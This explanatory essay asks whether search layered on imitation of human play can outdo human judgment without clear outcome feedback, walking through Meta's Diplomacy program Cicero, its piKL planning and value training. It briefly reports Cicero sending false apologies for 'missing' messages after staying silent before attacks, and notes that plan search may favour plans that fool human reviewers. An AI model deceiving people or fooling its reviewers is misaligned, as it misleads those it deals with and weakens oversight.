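# Can Search on Top of Imitation Exceed Human Judgment Without Clear Outcome Feedback?

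## What would it mean to exceed human judgment without outcome feedback?

Some AI systems choose actions in two stages. A model trained on records of human behaviour predicts what a person would do, and a planning procedure then looks for a better action by working out where several options lead. Cicero, which Meta built in 2022 to play the board game Diplomacy, worked this way. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate privately in pairs and then all move at once, competing for territories called supply centres. A player who controls a majority of the centres wins. If the game reaches a turn limit first, players are scored by how many centres they hold. In the online league that Cicero joined, games finished within two hours and gave a clear measure of how well each player had done.

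The director of a research institute choosing a strategy for the next ten years can work in much the same way, by listing the options, thinking through where each would lead and picking the most promising. But she has no clear measure of whether she chose well. Solid results may take years, by which time the field has moved on, and nobody can say how the programmes she turned down would have done. Her peers may not agree on whether the resulting work was important. Many decisions in public policy and business also lack clear feedback. Whether imitation plus search can beat human experts at these decisions is a separate question from whether AI can beat people at chess, programming or formal mathematics, where success can be checked with a rule book, a test run or a proof checker.

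### The parts of a decision

Firefighting offers a simple illustration of the parts of such a system. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues studied how commanders of fire companies make good decisions with no time to compare options. Kahneman and Klein (2009) report in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that the commanders usually thought of a single course of action, based on patterns they had absorbed over more than a decade. They then imagined carrying it out to check whether it would work at that fire. If they found a flaw, they modified the plan, and if they could not easily do so, they moved on to the next most plausible option.

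Each step has a counterpart in a machine. The first course of action that comes to the commander's mind is the output of a *policy*, which is anything that turns a situation into an action. Engineers can build an *imitation policy* by training a model on the orders of thousands of commanders until it predicts them well. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, defines imitation learning as acquiring a policy by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents. The commander's mental picture of how flames will spread through the building is a *simulator*, which supplies the consequences of an action. The sense that the imagined result is good enough comes from an *evaluator*. *Outcome feedback* is what the fire actually does after the commander gives the order. *Search*, or planning, means generating candidate actions, running them through the simulator and choosing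 among them by the evaluator's score. Klein's commanders searched very little, considering one option at a time until one seemed good enough, while a program can consider thousands.

Cicero had good versions of all four parts: a model of human play, the exact rules of the game, an estimate of each position's value, and game results to train that estimate on. For a research director, archives of past strategy decisions could supply an imitation policy, but a simulator of a scientific field would be a rough model at best. The evaluator would have to rely largely on somebody's opinion, because there is so little outcome feedback to correct it.

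A person's feedback can be either outcome feedback or opinion, though. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) uses the example of a cake. Someone who eats the cake and says it was tasty is reporting a consequence, and a system can learn from that. An expert who approves the recipe beforehand is rating an action without seeing its effects, which Silver and Sutton call prejudgement. Colleagues who praise the director's ten-year plan on the day she presents it are also prejudging it.

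### When experience teaches, and when it misleads

People have the same trouble learning from poor feedback. In 2001 the psychologist Robin Hogarth called learning environments *wicked* when their feedback is poor, misleading or missing, and *kind* when it is accurate, plentiful and linked to the actions that produced it. His example was an early twentieth-century New York physician known for spotting typhoid in its early stages. The physician felt patients' tongues before making his forecasts and did not wash his hands, so he passed the disease along and his forecasts were always right.

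Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, made the idea more exact by comparing the setting in which someone learns with the setting in which they apply the lesson. The environment is kind if the two match and wicked if they differ systematically. For example, a manager who hires only people who score above ten on a test never sees how the others would have performed. If her recruits also get excellent mentors, their good results are poor evidence for the test. If the local university lowers its standards without her noticing, the applicants she now sees differ from the ones she learned from.

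Random error does not make an environment wicked in this scheme, though Hogarth and colleagues add that predictions can be worse in a very noisy kind environment than in some wicked ones. If a test predicts performance only loosely, the environment is still kind, and a larger sample can help the manager estimate the relationship more accurately. But a larger sample may not correct a systematic mismatch, and a hundred more patients would only have made the typhoid doctor more confident in his judgment.

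Daniel Kahneman, a sceptic of expert intuition, and Klein, an admirer of it, agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the expert must have had enough opportunity to learn them through prolonged practice and rapid, unequivocal feedback. An expert's confidence is not a reliable sign that either condition holds. Chess and poker meet both conditions, although skill at poker only improves the odds of winning a hand. Picking individual stocks fails the first, because prices would already reflect any public information that predicted them. Kahneman and Klein think long-range political forecasting fails it too. They cite Philip Tetlock's long study, in which experienced experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers, and conclude that the task itself is impossible.

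The machine's chance of exceeding the expert depends on which condition fails. If a domain has no regularities, no planner will find any, and only luck will separate the machine from the expert. If the regularities exist but people get too little feedback to learn them, there is something for a machine to find that people have missed. Human experts are probably weaker in such a domain and therefore easier to exceed, but the imitation policy learns from those same experts, so it starts out weaker too.

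"Wicked" describes a task better than a profession, because most professions include both wicked tasks and others. An auditor may be skilled with accounts receivable but poor at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this pattern fractionated expertise and regard it as the rule. Research is probably just as uneven. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* argues that some parts of the research on making AI systems behave as intended are easier to evaluate than others.

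### How outcomes go missing

"No clear outcome feedback" covers several problems that call for different remedies.

Outcomes are sparse when there are few cases to learn from. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpected damage to their heat shielding. The outcome is quick and severe, but no crew has fought enough such fires to know the signs. A good simulator and lessons from similar buildings could each make up for some of the missing experience.

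Some outcomes become known only after a long delay. An intelligence analyst learns within days whether a short-term judgment was right but may wait years to find out about a long-term one. Researchers can avoid part of the delay by testing a method on old questions whose answers are now known, provided the method has no access to information from after the questions were asked. This doesn't solve the problem that the world changes, so a lesson that took ten years to learn may no longer apply.

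Poker outcomes are noisy because a player can make the right bet and lose. The result of one hand is almost no evidence of how well someone plays, but luck averages out enough over thousands of hands to make the results good evidence. The outcome of a government's decision to go to war is also noisy, and governments make too few such decisions for the luck to average out.

Other outcomes are unverifiable, meaning that no later event settles whether the decision was right, often because no one sees what would have happened under the option not taken. *Predictive judgment, continuity baselines, and earned deference in elite sport selection* describes how selected athletes receive coaching, funding and visibility, while excluded athletes often lose the conditions they would need to produce comparable evidence. A selector who waits twenty years still won't know whether she left out someone better.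 She could learn something about this from an experiment in which she admitted a few borderline athletes by lot. For other judgments, it is hard to say what the experiment would be. Whether a philosophical argument is sound, or whether a research agenda addressed the right questions, may remain a matter of opinion.

The ten-year strategy has all of these problems. A director makes perhaps two or three such choices in a career, luck plays a large part in each, the results come late, and no one finds out how the rejected alternatives would have turned out.

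### Better than which humans?

"Exceeding human experts" can mean several things. The easiest standard is beating the average expert. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that Cicero's mean score over 40 games was 25.8%, more than double the 12.4% average of its 82 opponents. Beating the best expert is harder. Cicero won an eight-game tournament with 21 entrants, but it ranked second among the 19 participants who played five or more games in the league, so it was not clearly the strongest player.

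In many fields, a pooled group of experts is even harder to beat, because individual errors partly cancel when judgments are combined. A system could beat each member of a panel and still lose to the panel's average. This comparison is especially fair here, because an imitation policy that learned from thousands of people already draws on something like a pool. The Diplomacy league did not test this, because every human played alone.

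Another standard is the judgment of experts who have more time. The league in which Cicero played allowed five minutes for each round of negotiation. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect this time pressure was one reason Cicero's occasional mistakes did not reveal that it was a machine. They propose longer negotiations, in which people plan in more detail, as a further challenge. A fast program can win a rushed contest without having better judgment than a minister's advisers would have after three weeks of work.

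All of these comparisons need a standard for deciding which judgment is better, and fields without scores have few such standards. According to Kahneman and Klein, researchers in Klein's tradition mostly rely on peer judgments to decide who counts as an expert. Kahneman's side prefers to compare professionals with a statistical model that makes the best use of the available information. An experienced clinician can easily outdo novices yet lose to the model. Tests of AI systems have a related defect. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) describes several ways an imitator could surpass the people it copies, but reports little evidence that this happens and notes that many benchmarks use human labels. Such a benchmark marks an answer wrong if it differs from the label, even when the answer is better.

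### The two arguments

*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* notes that people are often confused about how an agent trained only to mimic an expert could outperform that expert. The hopeful answer is that search provides the improvement. A planner that starts from what experts would do, and departs from it only for something better, should improve on its starting point. It needs an evaluator that can tell when something is better, and people often recognise answers they could not have produced. Kahneman and Klein give the puzzle of finding one word that goes with *dive*, *light* and *rocket*. Few people get it quickly, but everyone accepts "sky" on hearing it. They report the same of chess, where other grandmasters could see the merit of an idea of Fischer's or Kasparov's once somebody led them through it. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike adds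 that it is much easier to see who is playing a sport well than to play it well, and easier to choose a smartphone than to build one. If a model can learn this ability to recognise good answers from people, search can use it to evaluate far more candidates than any expert would think of, and keep the ones that experts would have endorsed.

That argument assumes that recognition still works when there is nothing to check against. Its examples only weakly support this, because the word puzzle draws on associations that nearly everybody shares, sport has a scoreboard, and the buyer has used phones before. Leike himself allows for exceptions. People also fail to use checks they have. Kahneman and Klein describe a puzzle about the price of a bat and a ball in which a few seconds of arithmetic would show that the tempting answer is wrong. About half the students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard gave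 that answer anyway.

The opposing argument is that search raises whatever the evaluator measures. If the evaluator learned its scores from human opinion, it will give a low score to any strategy that people undervalue, and the planner will discard that strategy however many candidates it examines. Silver and Sutton write that reliance on human prejudgement "usually leads to an impenetrable ceiling" on performance. They imagine an agent trained on the reasoning of experts from 5,000 years ago, which might have explained a physical problem by animism. People left animism behind by making hypotheses and running experiments, and in their view an agent without that contact with the world becomes an echo chamber, however sophisticated it is. Search could even do worse than plain imitation if, as a commenter in the forum discussion *A minimal viable product for alignment* argues, a process that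 selects plans because they look promising to a human reviewer will also select plans that fool the reviewer.

This second argument assumes that the evaluator's errors are common to the people it learned from and occur in exactly the options that search finds. If experts err mostly in different directions, an evaluator that learned from many of them could be more accurate than any one of them. The argument also assumes that the evaluator gets no correction from any other source. Silver and Sutton's history is good evidence that human thought as a whole needed experiments to advance, but it is weaker evidence about a single decision, where much of the relevant knowledge may already exist, scattered among experts who have never combined it.

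## How did Cicero plan on top of a model of human play?

In the hopeful argument, a planner starts from what experts would do and departs from it only for something better. Cicero had an explicit rule for when to depart, in which one number set how much better a move had to look before the program favored it over the move a person would probably make.

### The rules behind the planning

Diplomacy's map of Europe has 75 regions, 34 of them supply centres. On each turn, after private talks, players give an order to each of their armies and fleets. A unit can hold its place, move to a neighbouring region, or support another unit, including another player's. Fleets can also carry armies across water. When two units with equal support try to enter the same region, usually neither gets in, so a player acting alone makes little progress. Players therefore spend much of the talks discussing who will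 support whom, though their promises aren't binding.

A player who reaches 18 centres takes the whole score, but most games end before anyone does. According to Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Cicero's games stopped at the end of 1908, the eighth year on the game's calendar. Each player then received a share of the score proportional to the square of the number of centres they held. If the seven players finish with 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0 centres, the squares add up to 238, so the leader gets 42% of the score and the player with 5 centres, half as many, gets 10.5%. The average share is always one seventh, about 14.3%. Cicero's planner valued a position by the share of the final score that a player could expect from there.

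### A model of what people would do

To build Cicero, Bakhtin and colleagues trained a language model on records of 125,261 games from the site webDiplomacy, 40,408 of which included the players' messages. The model predicted the orders that all seven players would submit. Its inputs were the board, the recent orders and the messages that one player had sent and received, so its predictions changed as people talked. This model of human play was Cicero's anchor policy, the starting point for planning each turn.

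A player with several units has far too many combinations of orders to examine, so Cicero made a shortlist of 35 for each player. It took 30 from the anchor policy and another 30 from a policy that needed less compute, did not take messages as input, and had improved through self-play. It then kept the 35 with the highest probability under the anchor policy. The second policy could contribute good moves that people tend to miss, but only if they were humanlike enough to rank among those 35.

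If Cicero had simply played the move its anchor policy rated most likely, other players could have talked it into blunders. In one test position, the imitation policy gave England a 94% chance of shipping an army to Norway, the natural continuation of its opening. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium instead. England had made no such agreement, but the policy now gave a landing in Belgium an 85% chance. Brown and colleagues suspect that this happens because people rarely write such thanks unless there has been an agreement, so the model learned to associate the message with the move without learning that an agreement causes both. Meta AI's announcement, *CICERO* (2022), called an agent that relies on imitation alone "relatively weak and highly exploitable".

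They could also have dropped the human records and let copies of a program learn by playing one another. This works very well in chess and Go, but it had already failed in seven-player Diplomacy. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that DORA, an earlier program that learned this way, was superhuman at a two-player version of the game but played poorly in the seven-player game with anyone except copies of itself. ("No-press" Diplomacy is the variant without talk.) People use only a few of the many workable conventions for cooperating, so a program that settles on others is a bad ally however well it calculates.

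### Weighing value against likeness to people

Cicero's planning method, piKL, steers between these failures by looking for a policy that scores well and also stays close to the anchor policy. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced it. For a single player, piKL tries to maximise

$$U(\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,u(a) \;-\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau).$$

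Here $\tau$ is the anchor policy and $\pi$ is the new policy the planner is searching for. Each policy assigns a probability to every action $a$, and $u(a)$ is the action's value. The sum is the average value the player can expect from following $\pi$. $\lambda$ (lambda) sets the size of the penalty for departing from human play.

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, measures how far the new policy has departed:

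$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}.$$

The divergence is calculated by taking the logarithm of how many times likelier the new policy makes each action than the anchor policy did, then averaging over the actions the new policy would choose. It is zero when the two policies are the same, grows as the new policy puts more weight on actions people seldom take, and becomes infinite if the new policy gives any probability to an action to which the anchor policy gives none.

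When the other players' moves are held fixed, every action has a definite value and the best policy has a simple form:

$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; \tau(a)\, e^{u(a)/\lambda}.$$

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot improve it, so the marginal gain, $u(a) - \lambda\log(\pi(a)/\tau(a)) - \lambda$, must be equal for all actions. Solving for $\pi(a)$ gives the formula. If one action is worth $\lambda$ more than another, the planner multiplies the odds in its favour by $e$, or about 2.7. If it is worth $2\lambda$ more, the planner multiplies them by $e^2$, or about 7.4.

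A player might have three possible moves. People choose the common move 60% of the time, the less common move 30% and the rare move 10%. But the rarer a move is, the more it is worth. The common move is worth 0.1 of the final score, the less common move 0.2 and the rare move 0.4.

| Policy | Common move | Less common move | Rare move | Average value | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0 |
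| λ = 1 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.005 |
| λ = 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| λ = 0.01 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 1 | 0.40 | 2.30 |

At a λ of 1, the planner stays close to the human model, because the largest difference in value, 0.3, is small relative to λ. At 0.1, it favors the rare move but still sometimes plays others. Always playing the rare move would raise the average value to 0.40, but the penalty would be 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.23, leaving 0.17. The mixed policy has a lower average value, 0.30, but its penalty is only 0.08, leaving 0.22. At 0.01, the penalty hardly matters, and the planner nearly always plays the rare move.

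The player in this example goes from 0.16 to 0.40 without a better player to copy. The increase comes entirely from the values, so it is a real gain only if they are right. The formula also multiplies by the imitation probability, so a move that people would never make stays at zero however valuable it is. This kind of search can turn a rare human choice into the usual one, but a person or some other policy has to propose that choice first.

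### Predicting the other six players

In a real turn, the values are not fixed, because the value of an attack depends on what the other players do at the same time. The planner therefore works in rounds. In each round, it samples a set of orders for every player and applies the game's exact rules to find the resulting position. A value function, trained mainly through self-play, then estimates each player's share of the final score from that position. The planner keeps a running average of how well each action has done against the others' choices, puts those averages into the formula above, and blends the result into its current prediction. The new result has a weight of one half in the second round, one third in the third, and so on.

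Jacob and colleagues prove that the process settles into an equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing policy, given the penalty for departing from human play. They also prove that the final policy's KL divergence from the anchor is at most the highest possible reward divided by λ, which guarantees that a large λ keeps the planner near human play. This limit is loose. In the three-move example, a λ of 0.1 gives a limit of 4, but the actual divergence is 0.77.

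Cicero simulated only one turn ahead. It used the game's rules to compute exactly how a set of orders would change the board that turn, and the value function to estimate everything after that.

Cicero ran these rounds with one other player at a time because talks in Diplomacy are secret. If Italy and Austria agree on an attack, France cannot react to the agreement, so a planner that ran all seven players together and let France react would predict France's moves badly. Cicero ran 256 rounds between itself and England using their shared conversation, while the message-blind policy, which takes less compute, chose moves for the other five players. It then did the same for France, Germany and the rest.

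Cicero also allowed for differences between people by using six values of λ, spaced between 0.001 and 0.3, instead of one. It drew one of them at random for each player in each round. At 0.3, the three-move example gives probabilities of about 0.46, 0.32 and 0.21, which describes someone who mostly plays the usual moves. At 0.001, it describes someone who almost always plays the move with the highest value. Cicero's prediction was a blend of these types. The team then adjusted λ on more informal grounds. They raised it in volatile positions, where people seemed less sensitive to a given difference in value, and multiplied it by ten on the first turn so that Cicero would predict and play openings as varied as people's.

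A planner can help predict people, even though they do not plan like machines, because good players look ahead and a model that only imitates them tends to miss this. In chess, a model trained on players rated around 1900 picked the same move as such players 53.2% of the time. When Jacob and colleagues added a search that stayed close to the model, the figure rose to 54.3%. The search also made the program far stronger. With well-chosen settings, it won more than 85% of its games against the imitation model alone.

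The results in no-press Diplomacy were a little different. With a λ of 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as well as imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of the imitation policy. With a λ of 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search with no human anchor and predicted human orders better. It makes sense that a weak human anchor would help in a game where success depends on what the other players do, although the opponents here were imitation policies rather than people.

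Bakhtin and colleagues show how messages affected these predictions with three versions of one exchange. Cicero, playing France, was fighting England and proposed that they stop. In the first version, England agreed. Cicero predicted with 85% confidence that the English fleet would withdraw, so it pulled back its own fleet and began to move its armies off the coast. In the second, England replied that it could not trust France. Cicero put the chance of an English attack at about 90% and attacked first. In the third, England agreed on the condition that France also leave two territories it held. Cicero withdrew its fleet but kept its armies in place, because leaving would have made it too vulnerable. Cicero made these predictions by combining what people usually do after such a message with what the sender stood to gain by doing something else, without a separate lie detector at this stage.

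### Choosing Cicero's own orders

Cicero now had six separate predictions, but the other players were also making deals with one another that it could not see. Germany might have promised to support a French attack without Cicero knowing where. To allow for this, the program sampled 1,000 combinations of the others' orders and gave more weight to those that tend to occur together. It then chose its own action by the rule

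$$\arg\max_a \;\; u(a) + \lambda \log \tau(a), \qquad \lambda = 0.003,$$

where $u(a)$ is the action's average value against those weighted combinations. This is the earlier formula again, except that the program takes the single most probable action instead of drawing one at random.

With λ this small, similarity to human play does little more than break ties. In the three-move example, the common move is six times as likely as the rare one, which gives it an advantage of 0.003 × log 6, or about half a percentage point, in the final score. The rare move's value is thirty percentage points higher, so Cicero would play it. Cicero would choose the common move only if the two were nearly equal in value. The small preference was still useful because the anchor policy was conditioned on the conversation, so among moves of similar value, Cicero favoured the one that fitted what it had told other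 players.

Cicero chose its own moves with a λ of 0.003, which is lower than five of the six values it used to predict other players. A prediction should describe what people will do, including their habits, their mistakes and their tendency to do what they just said they would. If Cicero had used 0.003 for everyone, it would have expected an ally to break a promise for a gain of one or two percentage points, and it would have learned very little from conversations. Including people's mistakes made its predictions more accurate, but copying those mistakes had no such benefit when it chose its own move. At a λ of 1, the player in the example makes the common move more than half the time even though the rare move is worth four times as much. The same group's no-press program, Diplodocus, also followed human habits less closely than it assumed others might.

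Cicero relied heavily on its model of human play to predict what other people would do, but only lightly to choose its own actions. Such predictions are more useful to a research director when she needs to know how funders or rival institutes will react than when she needs to know whether a theory is true.

### Turning the plan into messages

The planner chose orders, and a second language model, with 2.7 billion parameters, wrote Cicero's messages to other players. If it had been trained only to imitate, this model would have written what people typically write, regardless of Cicero's plan. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore labelled every message in the training records with an *intent*, meaning the orders that the sender and the recipient would most likely submit if the conversation ended there. The model learned to write messages that fitted a given intent, and during a game the planner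 supplied the intent.

Cicero's half of the intent was the action it actually planned to play. For the recipient's half, it first narrowed the options to orders that the person might plausibly submit and that people might plausibly discuss in that conversation, then chose those that helped Cicero most. A message might then ask for support into Bulgaria because the planner had found that this support was valuable and that the neighbour might agree to it.

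Two expert players on the team compared messages from different versions of the model in 126 positions, without knowing which version wrote each message. They judged 93% of the full model's messages to be consistent with the plan, compared with 76% for a version that saw only the conversation. They rated 37% of the full model's messages as notably high in quality, compared with 21% for the conversation-only version.

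Many bad messages still remained, and several filters removed them. Sixteen classifiers, trained to tell real human messages from corrupted ones, rejected 53% of the model's messages during the league games as nonsense. Another filter rejected messages that made Cicero's planned orders seem less likely. A third predicted how the recipient would act after reading each message, then estimated how well Cicero's planned orders would do in response. The team used this last filter only where the choice of message mattered, in roughly 15% of cases, to remove the worst three of eight candidates. Expert players who had a preference agreed with the filter 62% of the time, so it was helpful but far from reliable.

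The filters had an apparently unplanned side effect. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes an account by Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero. When Cicero was about to attack another player, he recalls, every candidate message was honest about the attack, the filter rejected them all as harmful to Cicero, and the program sent nothing. On the next turn it would often apologise for not having seen the other player's message in time, presumably because people in the training records say this after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well unless Cicero used it twice on the same person. Zijlstra's explanation does not quite match the published design, in which the value filter would have kept five of the eight messages. Perhaps other filters rejected those five, or the separate model that decided whether to write at all decided against it.

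Cicero repeated this cycle whenever it sent or received a message, and submitted its latest plan when time ran out. It planned messages less deeply than moves, considering how a message would affect the current turn's orders but not how it would affect a relationship over the rest of the game. A person deciding whether to betray an ally in 1903 thinks about who will still talk to them in 1905. Cicero could account for this only to the extent that its value function had learned it from board positions.

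### Forty games against people

Cicero played 40 anonymous games in an online blitz league between 19 August and 13 October 2022, and sent 5,277 messages. It averaged a score of 25.8%, and its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. The scores in each game add up to 100%, so Cicero's score determines the average of the six opponents in that game. A more natural comparison is the 14.3% that an average player would get, and Cicero scored 1.8 times that.

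Cicero's rank depends on which players are counted. Nine of the 82 people had a higher average, but six of them had played only one game with it, and anyone can have one good game. Among the 46 participants with more than one game, Cicero came fourth, which puts it in the top 10%. Among the 19 with five or more, it came second to a person who averaged 35% over 11 games. That lead is large, but a single game's score can be anything from 0 to 100%, and the best of 18 people over so few games probably had some luck, so we can't tell from the trial which of the two was stronger. Cicero's first place in the league's tournament is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the ranking used each entrant's best three games and only six of the 21 entrants played five or more.

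These results are good evidence that Cicero was a strong player by human standards in fast games, though the time limit probably helped it. A person has five minutes to hold six conversations and work out their orders. Cicero ran each conversation on its own machine, with another machine updating the orders, and could answer most messages within 15 to 30 seconds.

Anonymity may also have helped Cicero. Brown and colleagues withheld the program's identity partly because players in earlier no-press experiments had tried to find the bot and attack it. This was a sensible way to measure skill at Diplomacy, but it means Cicero earned its score while people thought it was human.

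People disagreed about how good Cicero's strategy was. The blogger Zvi studied a sample game, called Cicero "mediocre at tactics and lousy at strategy", and thought the fixed ending in 1908 favoured it. One of Cicero's authors replied that expert players generally thought its strategy and tactics were extremely strong, perhaps expert level, and its dialogue weaker. The author also argued that the early finish had hurt Cicero, which was good at endgames. Zvi answered that a known ending changes how people play the earlier years, and they didn't resolve the point. The author had an obvious stake, but 40 games against people are better evidence than one game against bots. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) and USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) also attribute Cicero's success more to its moves than to its persuasion, based on later tests.

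The evidence for surpassing the best humans is stronger in no-press Diplomacy, where players cannot talk. Diplodocus entered a 200-game no-press tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Two versions of it had the highest average scores among participants who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third on a rating that adjusts for the strength of opponents. Dharna and colleagues describe both Diplodocus and Cicero as superhuman. There is a reasonable case for this with Diplodocus, but the case for Cicero is weaker because one regular opponent had a clearly higher average and nobody tested it against a field of the world's best negotiators with time to think.

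## How much of Cicero's strength depended on game results?

Cicero's planner improved on its model of human play only because it had good estimates of what each position was worth. Those estimates came from a value function trained on the final scores of games, some between people and others between copies of the program (self-play). Several related programs used less of this outcome feedback, and their results give some idea of how much search needs.

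### Where rules and results entered

Diplomacy's rules served as the simulator during play and also supplied results during training. A program with the rules and the scoring formula can play a game to the end and determine who won, so Meta could produce new results for as long as it was willing to pay for the computing.

It needed them because human games provided only about 100,000 final results, and a final result is very noisy evidence of what a mid-game position was worth. A player who is doing well in 1904 can lose an ally in 1906 and finish with nothing. For the no-press program Diplodocus, Bakhtin and colleagues report a standard error of 4 percentage points over 50 games against people. This implies that its score in a single game typically differed from its average by about 28 points (4 × √50).

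In self-play, the program worked out on each turn how likely each combination of orders was. It then adjusted its estimate for the current position to reduce the error

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(V(s) - \sum_{a} \sigma(a)\, V(f(s,a))\Big)^2 .$$

Here $s$ is the current position and $V(s)$ is its estimated value to a player. The variable $a$ is a combination of orders for all seven players, $\sigma(a)$ is the probability the planner gives it, and $f(s,a)$ is the board that results under the rules. The sum is the average estimated value of the positions that might come next, so training moves $V(s)$ toward the function's own estimates one turn later.

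At the end of the game, training uses the real score instead of an estimate. Suppose that before the last turn a player is equally likely to finish with 30% or 10% of the score. If the function's estimate for that position is 12%, training moves the estimate towards 20%. Estimates for positions one turn earlier are then trained on a better estimate, and over many games the final scores influence estimates all the way back to the opening.

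The players didn't talk in these games, because simulating the conversations would have taken too much computation. Instead, the team anchored all seven players to a single model of the orders that people submit together. When two people privately agree to attack a third, their orders reflect the agreement, so the model could reproduce some of the coordination without any conversation.

Whether the simulated players coordinated made a big difference to what the value function learned. Bakhtin and colleagues tested several value functions against six agents that coordinated their moves. Those based on human games scored 45% and 46%. Self-play between players who acted independently raised this only to 47%, while self-play between players who coordinated raised it to 55%. Against agents that acted independently, self-play between independent players scored 26% and self-play between coordinating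 players scored 22%. Simulated games are good training for facing opponents who behave like the simulated players. A research director who simulated her field would need to get the behaviour of funders and rival institutes right before she could trust the results.

Game results influenced even the parts of Cicero that only imitated people. The models' inputs included the player's rating, which came from past games on the site. In tests of the imitation model, the team set the rating high so that the model would copy strong players rather than typical ones. Without game results, it would have been much harder to know whom to copy. An institute that wanted to imitate good research directors would probably have to identify them by reputation.

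### Search without self-play

Bakhtin and colleagues measured how much self-play contributed by giving Cicero's planner a value function trained only on human games. They then ran 280 simulated games for each pairing of one program with six opponents. An average player scores 14.3%.

| Program | Score against six imitation agents | Score against six copies of Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 14.3% | 4.5% |
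| Search with values from human games | 25.8% | 8.2% |
| Full Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |

The 25.8% matches Cicero's average against people by coincidence. Against imitation agents, search without self-play achieved about two thirds of full Cicero's improvement over imitation (11.5 of 17.7 percentage points). Against copies of Cicero, it achieved about 38% (3.7 of 9.8 points).

Games against copies of Cicero probably predict performance against good human players better than games against the imitation agents do, because the imitation agents were easy to exploit. In the human records, players who exchange a lot of friendly messages are usually on good terms, so an imitation agent tends to treat anyone who writes a lot as a friend. A version of Cicero that sent about four times as many messages scored 50.4% against these agents but only 15.7% against copies of Cicero.

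SearchBot, an earlier program for no-press Diplomacy, did well against people without using self-play. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, trained it on 46,148 online games. Its imitation policy learned only from players with above-average ratings, and its value function learned to predict final scores. On each turn, SearchBot took the most likely orders for each player and played combinations of them forward for another two or three turns, with everyone following the imitation policy. It then applied the value function to the resulting positions. To look for an equilibrium, it repeated this for hundreds or thousands of rounds, which typically took 2 to 20 minutes per turn.

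SearchBot's average score was 26.6% in 116 anonymous games against people, compared with 14.3% for an average player. It ranked 17th of 901 players on a rating that adjusts for opponents' strength.

Gray and colleagues also invited the players who had finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention to look for weaknesses. In each game, one expert faced six copies of the same program. The experts averaged 22.5% against the imitation policy and 5.7% against SearchBot, which adds search to that policy. They played only 35 games against each program, but the difference is large, and they played the imitation policy first, so practice should have helped them against SearchBot. Against an older imitation program, SearchBot did far better than its own imitation policy did, even when it considered only two actions for each player.

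Jacob and colleagues got similar results with piKL-HedgeBot, which added the penalty for departing from human play. They filled the seven seats at random from a pool of eight programs. piKL-HedgeBot's average score was 32.9%, compared with 7.9% for the imitation policy it started from. A version that searched without the penalty scored 31.3%, so most of the improvement came from search.

piKL-HedgeBot's value function got some extra help from the rules. The team took positions from human games and had an imitation policy play them forward for four to eight phases. They then trained a new value function to predict the old one's estimates for the positions it reached. This added no new final scores, but it made better use of the existing ones, presumably because positions nearer the end of a game are easier to judge. An exact simulator can partly make up for a shortage of results.

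The Maia model of chess players rated around 1900 learned from roughly 10 million online games. When Jacob and colleagues added search and let it depart fairly freely from human play, it scored 92% to 94% against the model alone, with only 50 simulated lines of play per move. Search on a model of professional Go players did about as well. The team did not test these programs against people. Beating the 1900 model is easier than beating the players it copies, because it plays hundreds of rating points below them.

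Search can therefore improve on imitation by a wide margin without self-play, and in no-press Diplomacy it beat most human players without self-play. But all these value functions learned from final results, and every program searched with the exact rules of its game. A comparable system for research strategy would need records of tens of thousands of ten-year strategies, a score for how each turned out, and a reliable way to predict the results of any new strategy.

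### What self-play added

In trials against humans, SearchBot, which didn't use self-play, averaged 26.6%, and the two versions of Diplodocus, which did, averaged 27% and 26%. The programs faced different people, with different time limits and scoring rules, so the similar averages don't mean that the programs were equally strong or that self-play added nothing.

Games between programs give a fairer comparison. In a mixed pool of no-press programs, Bakhtin and colleagues found that the two versions of Diplodocus averaged 28% and 29%. HedgeBot, which had the same network design but learned its values from human games, averaged 14%. piKL-HedgeBot's score of 32.9% came from an easier pool, so it isn't comparable with these figures.

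Bakhtin and colleagues think Diplodocus did better partly because it learned through self-play to evaluate positions that require accurate play. One example is a stalemate line, a defensive formation that the attackers cannot break if the defenders give exactly the right orders. An imitation policy sometimes gives the wrong orders, so a value function based on its play will undervalue the defence, but self-play between stronger players corrects this.

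Diplodocus's two versions placed first and third in a tournament in which each played 50 games. The better version was rated 181, and the person just behind it was rated 162 after only 13 games. Bakhtin and colleagues say the margins of error are too large to show conclusively that Diplodocus outperforms the best human players. The tournament also showed no clear difference between Diplodocus and BRBot, which had learned by playing against imitation models and averaged 23%.

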